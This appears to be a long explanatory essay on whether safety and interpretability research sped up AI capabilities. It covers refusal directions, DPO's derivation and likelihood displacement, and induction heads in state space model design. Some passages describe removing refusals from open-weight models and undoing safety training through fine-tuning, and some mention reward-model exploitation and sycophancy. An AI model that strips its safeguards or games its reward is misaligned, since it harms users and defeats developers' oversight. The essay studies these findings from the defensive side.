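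*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of tasks the model can't do. The directions for these types differed considerably, yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more of everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction mostly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests it should turn down for other reasons. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, accordingly treats accounts of how safety training works inside a model as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not as settled explanations.

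### Training changes more than the refusal

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that refusal training also affects the rest of the model. They scored every weight by how much it supported harmful answers, excluded those that mattered for harmless tasks, and set the highest-scoring weights that remained to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, removing 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the Llama model's eight billion) greatly reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that disable refusal.

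Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The harmful weights were easier to separate from useful ones in models that had been through alignment training. In checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B, the part of this separation that doesn't depend on refusal appeared only once preference training began. So alignment training reorganises the model internally even though refusal stays brittle.

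The team applied the same method to emergent misalignment. They removed a different small set of weights before fine-tuning the model on bad advice. The model still learned to give bad advice, but it showed less of the broad misbehaviour that usually follows. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect, which suggests that the two problems have different causes.

Orgad and colleagues describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense". The altered models refused too often and followed instructions less well, and fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of what the researchers had removed.

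### Safety judgements during pretraining

If safety training stays shallow when it comes last, developers could start it earlier. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text. This makes the model practise judging text as it goes along, which pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs does not. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and used the same format in fine-tuning.

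A model trained this way recognised 91 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 per cent for one that saw the verdicts only in fine-tuning, and it was harder to attack. The team also used a small invented world of drugs and their effects to show why removing dangerous text may not be enough. A model that had read only which harms each drug causes could often work out which drug to use to cause a given harm, even though the researchers had deleted every statement of that kind.

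The protection depended on the developer keeping control of the model, because the developer had to mix some of its own examples into the customer's fine-tuning data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these measures, the rate of harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0 to 79.5 per cent. Even harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to 20.75 per cent.

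### Who gained more

The refusal direction gave defenders a more efficient way to train models. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that various attacks all suppress this direction. Instead of searching for new attack prompts during training, they trained models to refuse while the direction was suppressed. This made three models more robust and took much less compute than existing adversarial training methods. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the process so that the model develops several independent ways of refusing.

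The same finding made it easier to remove refusals from models whose weights are public, and public tools now automate the work, as *INSEP* (2026) notes. Arditi and colleagues discussed this risk when they published, arguing that people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so their paper only "marginally lowers the bar" and doesn't substantially change the risks of releasing weights. That was a reasonable judgement about what was possible, but making something easier can also lead more people to do it. None of these papers measured how many people used the finding or what harm they did with it.

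Defences for public weights have struggled against attackers who adapt. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites one defence that let 49 to 68 per cent of attempts through in its own evaluation, and another that an adaptive attacker defeated 65 per cent of the time. It proposes accepting that attackers will remove refusals, and making the resulting answers unreliable. *INSEP* reports better protection across eight models, and notes that earlier defences had each faced at most one attack of the relevant kind. Defences of this sort also can't protect models that people have already downloaded, whereas attackers can apply a new finding to all of those models.

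Attackers therefore probably gained more where weights are public, though defenders seem to have gained more where a company hosts the model itself. Many of the attacks Qi and colleagues explained were already known, while two defenses, recovery examples and constrained fine-tuning, were new. Users of a hosted model also can't edit its weights.

On the first of the four questions, the shallow-alignment case is one of the clearest in favour of explanations. The recovery examples followed directly from the diagnosis. Finding them by trial and error would probably have been slow, because hardly anyone would write a harmful answer that breaks off partway into an apology, and a model would rarely produce one. The explanation also passed tests it could have failed, such as the comparison of early and uniform constraints. The gains extended to unfamiliar attacks on the same model but were much weaker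 against harmful fine-tuning. The single direction did not carry over well to reasoning models.

Neither explanation led to much improvement in capabilities. Recovery training slightly lowered helpfulness, and the constrained objective lowered Llama's maths accuracy somewhat, but not Gemma's. The main commercial benefit is that a company can offer fine-tuning to its customers with less risk that the model stops refusing harmful requests.

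## Preference training: a derivation that simplified the method

Safety training usually includes preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. People often can't write down what makes an answer good, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. RLHF was the first widely used way to train language models on such comparisons. In 2023, researchers used a short piece of algebra to turn it into DPO, a much simpler method. Preference training is also the best-known disputed case of capability spillover, because the training that made models safer also made chatbots useful products.

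### RLHF in three steps

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for preference training. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers and keeps a frozen copy of the result, called the reference model.

The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. From these choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), such that

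P(people prefer a to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ is the same function as in the constrained fine-tuning objective, turning any number into a value between 0 and 1. If one answer scores 2 points more than the other, people should prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

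E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model being trained, which writes the answers y, and π₀ is the reference model. KL is the divergence Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with base models, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The reward model is only accurate for answers like those it was trained on, so without the penalty π could drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, such as the long run of "yes" in the grader example.

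Preference training works on whole answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning teaches one token at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that it also shows a model what to avoid. But it takes much more computing. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, *Large Language Models* (2026) gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the fine-tuning on demonstrations and 60 for the PPO stage. These figures don't cover the whole process.

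### The algebra

Suppose the reward model is fixed and π can be any probability distribution over answers. For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over answers that π writes, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

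r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*. If β is 1, for example, and one answer scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is e², or about 7.4, times as large under π* as in the reference model.

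Researchers already knew this formula, but it was hard to use because nobody can add up a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that they didn't need to. People's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it drops out:

P(people prefer y⁺ to y⁻) = σ( β log( π*(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π*(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

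The reward has disappeared from the formula. A developer can put the model being trained in the place of π* and adjust its weights until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

This method, DPO, uses ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model, no reinforcement learning and no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent in the form DPO uses, which implies the same preferences and the same best model.

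### One pair, with numbers

This example uses one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and sets β to 0.1, the default in the original paper. The figures below are invented. They are natural logarithms of the probability the model gives to each whole answer, so they are large and negative.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap gained since the start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
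| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome A | −40 | −45 | 7 | 0.403 |
| After training, outcome B | −45 | −50 | 7 | 0.403 |

Before training, the model equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. In outcome A, the preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5. Multiplying the gap of 7 by β gives 0.7. The implied probability that people choose the preferred answer is now σ(0.7), or 0.668, and the loss is 0.403.

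The gradient raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x) with the same weight, which is β times the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.05 at the start and 0.033 in outcome A, so updates are smaller for pairs the model already ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the probability and weighted every pair equally, the model could degenerate.

In outcome B, the preferred answer is about twenty times less likely than it was before training, yet the loss is the same as in outcome A because the loss depends only on the gap. This became DPO's best-known fault.

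### How well it worked

In the first experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge, a DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, a kind of text neither model had seen in preference training, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36 per cent of the time and PPO's 26 per cent.

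The team also ran an experiment with film reviews in which they knew the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Two methods with the same objective can differ in this way because the derivation shows only that they share a best solution, not how close either gets to it in practice. The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion weights.

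### Toxicity that DPO bypassed

Knowing the best solution to an objective also doesn't reveal what training changes inside a network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small, old model. They made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, each pair containing one ordinary and one toxic continuation, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the ordinary ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

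Each layer of such a model contains a block of neurons whose output is

Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = a(kᵢ · x)

where x is the model's internal state, kᵢ determines which states activate neuron i, a is a fixed function, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the state. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal state and searched for neurons whose vᵢ pointed the same way. Several of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the final state was enough to lower the toxicity score to 0.305.

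After DPO, these neurons were still there and their vectors had hardly changed. Nearly all the model's weights had moved by tiny amounts, which together shifted the internal state away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. So DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. To check this, the researchers multiplied kᵢ by ten for just seven of the neurons. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, and the usual measures of text quality stayed about the same.

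The experiment shows that the ability survived, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by quietening those neurons. A component can be enough to bring a behaviour back even if training mainly changed something else. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took models from before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity, leaving everything else unchanged. This produced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and between 2.5 and 16.5 per cent in newer Llama, Gemma and Mistral models.

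The rest came from small shifts in very many neurons. Neurons that pushed the model towards toxicity became less active, and those that pushed against it became more active. When the researchers copied all of these shifts into the original models, toxicity fell more than it did with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two.

The corrected account led to a new method. Yang and colleagues shifted each neuron's activity according to whether it wrote towards or away from toxicity, without training or preference pairs. At a moderate setting, this cut Llama's toxicity score to 0.183, compared with 0.241 for DPO, and Mistral's to 0.098, compared with 0.191. However, the models' text matched real Wikipedia sentences less well, which offsets part of the gain. Lee and colleagues had suggested removing the toxic regions or updating only those weights, but these approaches look less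 promising given the later finding that the effect is spread so widely.

Recent work mostly supports the view that preference training adds a shift on top of what a model already knows. *MetaSteer* (2026) treats DPO as approximately adding one fixed direction to the model's internal state. The mathematics is exact only at the token where the two answers first differ, and a single direction can't represent behaviour that depends on context. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights for harmful answers in aligned models, which also suggests that these models keep the ability to produce such answers. Neither toxicity study used a model with more than about 8 billion weights, so it is uncertain how much of the detail holds for the largest models.

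### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

By 2024 several groups had noticed that outcome B in the table happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement. It can be harmless if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, but that probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

They showed this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. In one set-up, they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely. Earlier explanations for such drops were long answers, multiple training examples or too small a model. None of these explains the result, because the training used one prompt and one-word answers, and a bigger model, Llama-3-8B, could also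 lose most of the preferred word's probability.

Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each token by a vector W, and a token's score depends on how well W lines up with the internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), so any other token z gains in proportion to

W(z) · ( W(y⁺) − W(y⁻) )

In a simplified illustration, the words lie on a single line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". If we ignore changes to the word vectors, a step in that direction changes the scores by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both.

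For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. Let H⁺ be the sum of the states along the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum along the rejected one. The score, called CHES, is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

and a higher value predicts more displacement. The theory behind it treats the internal states as if training could change them directly, so it needed a test on real models. The researchers sorted a standard preference dataset by the score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained on each group separately. In all the models they tried, a higher-scoring group produced a larger fall in the probability of preferred answers. The two alternatives, counting how many edits turn one answer into the other and comparing only the final internal states, didn't predict it.

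The practical danger appeared when researchers used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to each request and trained it to prefer refusals. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the requests. After training, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

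Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy of adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the problem returned when more were kept. Most of the pairs flagged as dangerous consisted of two refusals or two harmful answers. A developer could have guessed that training on such pairs would have little effect, but probably not that it would have the opposite of the intended effect.

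### What later work says about displacement

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to a lack of normalisation and connects it with disturbances in Z(x), the quantity that cancelled in the derivation. DPO does not account for answers outside its pairs, so probability can shift to them. This could be compatible with the geometric account, which predicts which pairs cause the shift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for leaving the reference model. It proves a condition that the penalty must meet to resist displacement, and a new loss built on that condition reduced displacement in tests. Nobody has shown that the condition is sufficient.

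The fault also appears in a model that handles both images and text. *ACPO* (2026) tracked this model's implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio in the DPO loss. Under standard DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. Nearly all of the gap came from suppressing the rejected answer. The paper's remedy keeps the preferred answer steady and puts most of the pressure on the rejected one.

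The advice to discard similar pairs is also disputed. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs contain useful information and proposes a training curriculum that keeps them. On Llama-3-8B, its method beat two modified losses designed to prevent displacement. Maths is a special case because few answers to a problem are correct, so displaced probability will usually land on a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at maths and reasoning.

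### What developers use now

DPO has not replaced reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as fine-tuning on good answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, an algorithm that drops one of the extra networks PPO needs. Lambert divides training similarly and says the last stage is for tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. So DPO made reinforcement learning unnecessary for learning preferences, and reinforcement learning then became important for these other tasks. Lambert also notes that large companies often keep their newest methods secret, so the best evidence comes from open models.

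The report on one of these, *Olmo 3* (2025), found that a high contrast between the two answers was critical to DPO's gains. Many of its pairs combined an answer from a model with 32 billion weights and one from a model with 0.6 billion. This fits Razin and colleagues' advice to use pairs whose answers are clearly distinct, but the developers drew instead on delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer.

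Strong contrast also carries a risk, because the larger model may differ from the smaller one in many ways and DPO can teach all of them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by GPT produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model.

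DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to preferences. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made of many specialist sub-networks that became less accurate after ordinary DPO. The model's developers noticed that the settings for spreading work among the sub-networks were meant for much higher learning rates. They switched those settings off during DPO and got the expected improvement.

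### Did RLHF speed up AI?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with RLHF and released it in November 2022. By one widely reported estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and led a team there until 2021, defended the research in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate what it does and train it on their evaluations. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical because human judgement is so expensive. Until someone had made this simple version work, nobody could study harder problems, such as what to do when people can't judge an AI's work. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques.

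He also argued that the harm was small. In his view, training on good demonstrations worked nearly as well, other developers would have found RLHF as models became more useful, and avoiding RLHF would have hidden what models could do until their abilities jumped more suddenly later. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The main objection in the comments on the post was that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and put the resulting investment in AI at around 10 billion dollars. Christiano replied that the chat interface, free access and the public's ignorance of recent progress mattered more. He later accepted as plausible that the 10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of total investment, if the total was 200 to 500 billion dollars.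 He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

Neither side had a clean comparison. Commenters compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained on highly rated answers, with its text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the difference was modest, but the training data may also have differed. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved erratically in public, as a product without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

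Lambert's later assessment is less favourable to Christiano's claim about demonstrations. He credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success, and says that although many papers seemed to match it with simple fine-tuning, researchers have repeatedly found preference training hard to do without. But he says it mostly changes a model's style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. Making a model more pleasant and reliable to use may bring in money that pays for the next model, but it doesn't necessarily enable the model to solve harder problems.

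A different commenter posed a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it, and if not, they are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, has value, and that people have to compare the size of the costs and benefits. He is right, but acting sooner or differently affects the costs as well as the benefits. If getting RLHF a year early helped alignment research, it also gave companies a better product a year early.

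In 2023, Anthropic agreed with Christiano that RLHF was safety research. It said that its work on constitutional AI, automated tests and debate would not have been possible without RLHF, and that more honest models can help with alignment research. It added that developers have a reason to invest in safety when alignment makes models more valuable. This last argument depends on seeing the spillover as a benefit, so it will only persuade people who are less worried about faster progress. Because Anthropic sells models trained with these methods and Christiano was judging his own work, their accounts of what RLHF made possible are useful evidence, but not neutral estimates of the balance between safety benefits and faster progress.

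### What came from understanding

The dispute is about gains from RLHF's existence, which did not require anyone to explain the method. ChatGPT came out about six months before the DPO paper, so ChatGPT's success was a spillover from safety research but not from understanding why RLHF works.

The derivation itself made preference training cheaper and easier. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says it greatly simplified the implementation and made training more stable. That helps both a small team that wants a model to refuse dangerous requests and anyone who wants a better product. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten reports on leading image generators and found that they had settled on a combination of DPO and GRPO for the reinforcement learning stage. None of the evidence shows that safety work benefited before commercial work did. Safety researchers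 and commercial developers both had the method from the day it was published, and commercial use now looks like the larger share.

DPO is a stronger example of an explanation leading to a method than any of the earlier ones. The formula came first, and each term in the loss follows from it, including the weight that prevents the model from degenerating. Trial and error might have found something similar, since training that makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely already existed, but the version without the right weight failed. However, the derivation explains only which model is optimal under the RLHF objective, not why human comparisons should produce good behaviour in situations the comparisons didn't cover.

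Experiments on Reddit posts and news articles supported the derivation's main practical promise, but only for small models and ordinary tasks. The algebra had not ruled out displacement, which was observed later. Razin and colleagues' account of displacement passed a sharper test by predicting which data would do damage. It also benefited safety more clearly, because displacement did the most harm when models were being trained to refuse. Lee and colleagues' account partly failed when others tested it on more models, and the corrected version was more useful. The original account's first practical product was a way to undo the training by changing seven neurons, which helps anyone who has a model's weights and wants to restore its toxicity.

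## Induction heads and attention sinks: explanations that fed new model designs

The algebra behind DPO helped both safety teams and commercial developers, because both train models on preferences. Researchers have also explained parts of the transformer itself, and others have used those explanations to design language models that run faster or handle long texts better. Two examples are induction heads and attention sinks, which both concern attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Anthropic's interpretability team described induction heads in 2022 as part of its safety research. The explanation of attention sinks came a year later, mostly from researchers who wanted better performance.

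### How attention looks things up

For each token, an attention head computes three vectors from the model's internal state: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what to look for, the key represents what a token can match, and the value is the information that the head copies when a match is good. At token i, the head gives token j the weight

a(i, j) = exp( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d ) / Σₘ exp( qᵢ · kₘ / √d )

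where d is the length of the vectors and m runs over token i and every token before it. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. The weights are positive and always sum to 1, a detail that matters later for attention sinks.

This makes attention good at finding things, but it takes a lot of computation and memory. The model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. While writing, it also has to store the keys and values of every token so far in the KV cache, which grows with each new token.

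### Copying in two steps

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of attention heads that together copy from earlier text. Suppose each word is one token, and a model has read "Ines Moreau called. Please ring Ines" and has to predict the next word.

1. In an early layer, a head attends from each token to the token just before it and copies information about that token. The state at "Moreau" now includes a record that "Ines" came before it.

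2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Ines" forms a query that matches any token with such a record. It attends to "Moreau" and raises the score of "Moreau" as the next word.

A single layer can't do this, because the second head needs the record the first one wrote. The rule works for any two words, including names that never appeared in the training data. Olsson's team therefore identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

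They also made the much broader proposal that induction heads produce most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model's growing ability to predict a text as it reads more of it, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They analysed 34 transformers and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted the timing of one event also shifted the other, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The team acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

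Later theory has partly explained how induction heads form in small models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights. Only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the text's length.

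Olsson's team hoped that reverse-engineering models would eventually help people fix safety problems and anticipate new ones. In-context learning was a sensible place to start because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to predict. But the first people to use the result to build something were trying to replace attention.

### What state space models lacked

A state space model processes text with a running summary instead of a lookup. For each token it updates a state x of fixed size from the input u, and computes an output y:

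xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. Writing the thousandth word takes no more computation than the tenth, because the model never goes back to the earlier text. In 2022 such models did very well on audio and time series but were clearly worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) asked whether these models lacked an ability that attention has, or whether transformers had just received more tuning and better hardware support.

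The team took two toy tasks from the research on induction heads. In one, a special marker appears in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to output whatever followed the marker the first time. In the other, associative recall, the model receives pairs of letters and digits, then one of the letters again, and has to output the digit paired with it. The team tested small two-layer models on both tasks, then trained models of about 125 million weights on web text. They measured performance on text by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

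| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 (new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came straight after a particular token, and comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. In its simplest form, it computes

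output = Q × diag( shift(K) × V )

Q, K and V are signals computed from the input, as in attention. The shift step is a small state space model that stores the last few tokens, and the diag step is another that can hold information for the rest of the text. In the example below, the layer has to recall which digit followed "a". Shift moves its input along by one token, and diag keeps a running total.

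| | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (1 for "a") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shift(K) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V (the digit) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| shift(K) × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q (1 for "a") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first multiplication stores a digit only if "a" came just before it, and the last one releases the stored digit only when "a" appears again. This is close to the two steps of an induction head, but it uses a running total instead of a search. A real layer does the same with many learned signals at once.

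H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer on web text, while the older state space designs were more than 3 points behind. A hybrid that added two attention layers to H3 beat the transformer by one point. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights, and the 1.3-billion-weight version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

The table also gives a reason for caution. Adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task almost completely, brought its perplexity down to 19.8, only 0.2 points worse than the H3 hybrid. So H3's special layer improved perplexity very little for models that keep some attention, as nearly all the successful ones later did. S4D also did better than Gated State Spaces on the toy tasks but worse on web text.

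### A test that was too easy

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 two months later. It replaced H3's state space models with long learned filters, allowed any number of multiplications, and again used recall and induction tasks from mechanistic interpretability to guide the design. A Hyena model with 335 million weights and no attention matched a transformer's perplexity using 20 per cent less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens, a Hyena layer ran about 100 times as fast as optimised attention.

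*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) trained 17 models on the same data and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed a strong transformer, although these earlier results had suggested that attention might soon be unnecessary. Tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as a character's surname, accounted for 82 per cent of the gap, though they made up only 6.4 per cent of all tokens. On these tokens, an H3 model had a perplexity of 6.75, compared with 2.16 for a slightly smaller transformer. On all other tokens the two were nearly equal, at 12.60 and 12.45.

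The missing ability was therefore associative recall, even though H3 and Hyena had scored almost perfectly on toy tests of it. Arora and colleagues attributed this mismatch to the tests, which required only one recall per text, always at the same position, with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances and with a large vocabulary. H3 and Hyena apply the same filters to every text, so they handle varying distances inefficiently. A transformer with 70 million weights was better at recall than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

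So the explanation was right about which ability mattered, but the test researchers built from it measured that ability poorly. Anthropic's blackmail test was a similarly poor measure for models trained on near-copies of the test.

### Letting the text decide what to keep

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, took the next step. Dao had also worked on H3. They made several of the state space model's settings depend on the current token, so that the model can decide what to store and what to skip. In the simplest case,

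g = σ( w · uᵢ + b )

xᵢ = (1 − g) xᵢ₋₁ + g uᵢ

where w and b are learned and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If g is near 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory, and if g is near 1, it replaces the memory with the new token. Gu and Dao call this selection.

Gu and Dao write that the idea builds on intuition from two toy tasks, induction heads and selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens and ignore filler of varying length between them. They also reject part of the reasoning behind H3, arguing that multiplying signals together can't help a model deal with varying distances. In their selective copying test, a plain state space layer scored 18.3 per cent, the same layer inside H3's design scored 57.0, and a selective layer without H3's multiplications scored 97.0. On the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and then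 solved sequences of more than a million perfectly, while no other method coped with more than twice the training length.

However, Mamba kept the overall shape of H3's layer and merged it with another standard component into a single repeated block. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3 per cent on a set of common language tests, compared with 59.1 for a transformer of the same size trained on the same data and 58.0 for the H3 hybrid. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to make these models respond to content while keeping their settings fixed.

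Selection made better use of a fixed-size memory, but the memory was still limited. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved that to answer every question in a harder, multi-question version of the recall task, any model with a running state needs that state to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Their model, Based, combines two kinds of attention that take little compute. One is exact but covers only the last 64 or so tokens. The other, linear attention, covers the whole text but replaces the exponential in the attention weights with an approximation that fits in a fixed-size state.

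With about 1.3 billion weights, Based generated text up to 24 times as fast as a transformer running optimised attention, and its overall perplexity was close to the transformer's (7.43 against 7.26). But on extracting facts from US Food and Drug Administration documents, the transformer scored 73.2 per cent, Based 24.4 per cent and Mamba 12.9 per cent. Designers who want both speed and reliable recall therefore have a good reason to keep some full attention, as H3's hybrid did.

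### Hybrids in 2025 and 2026

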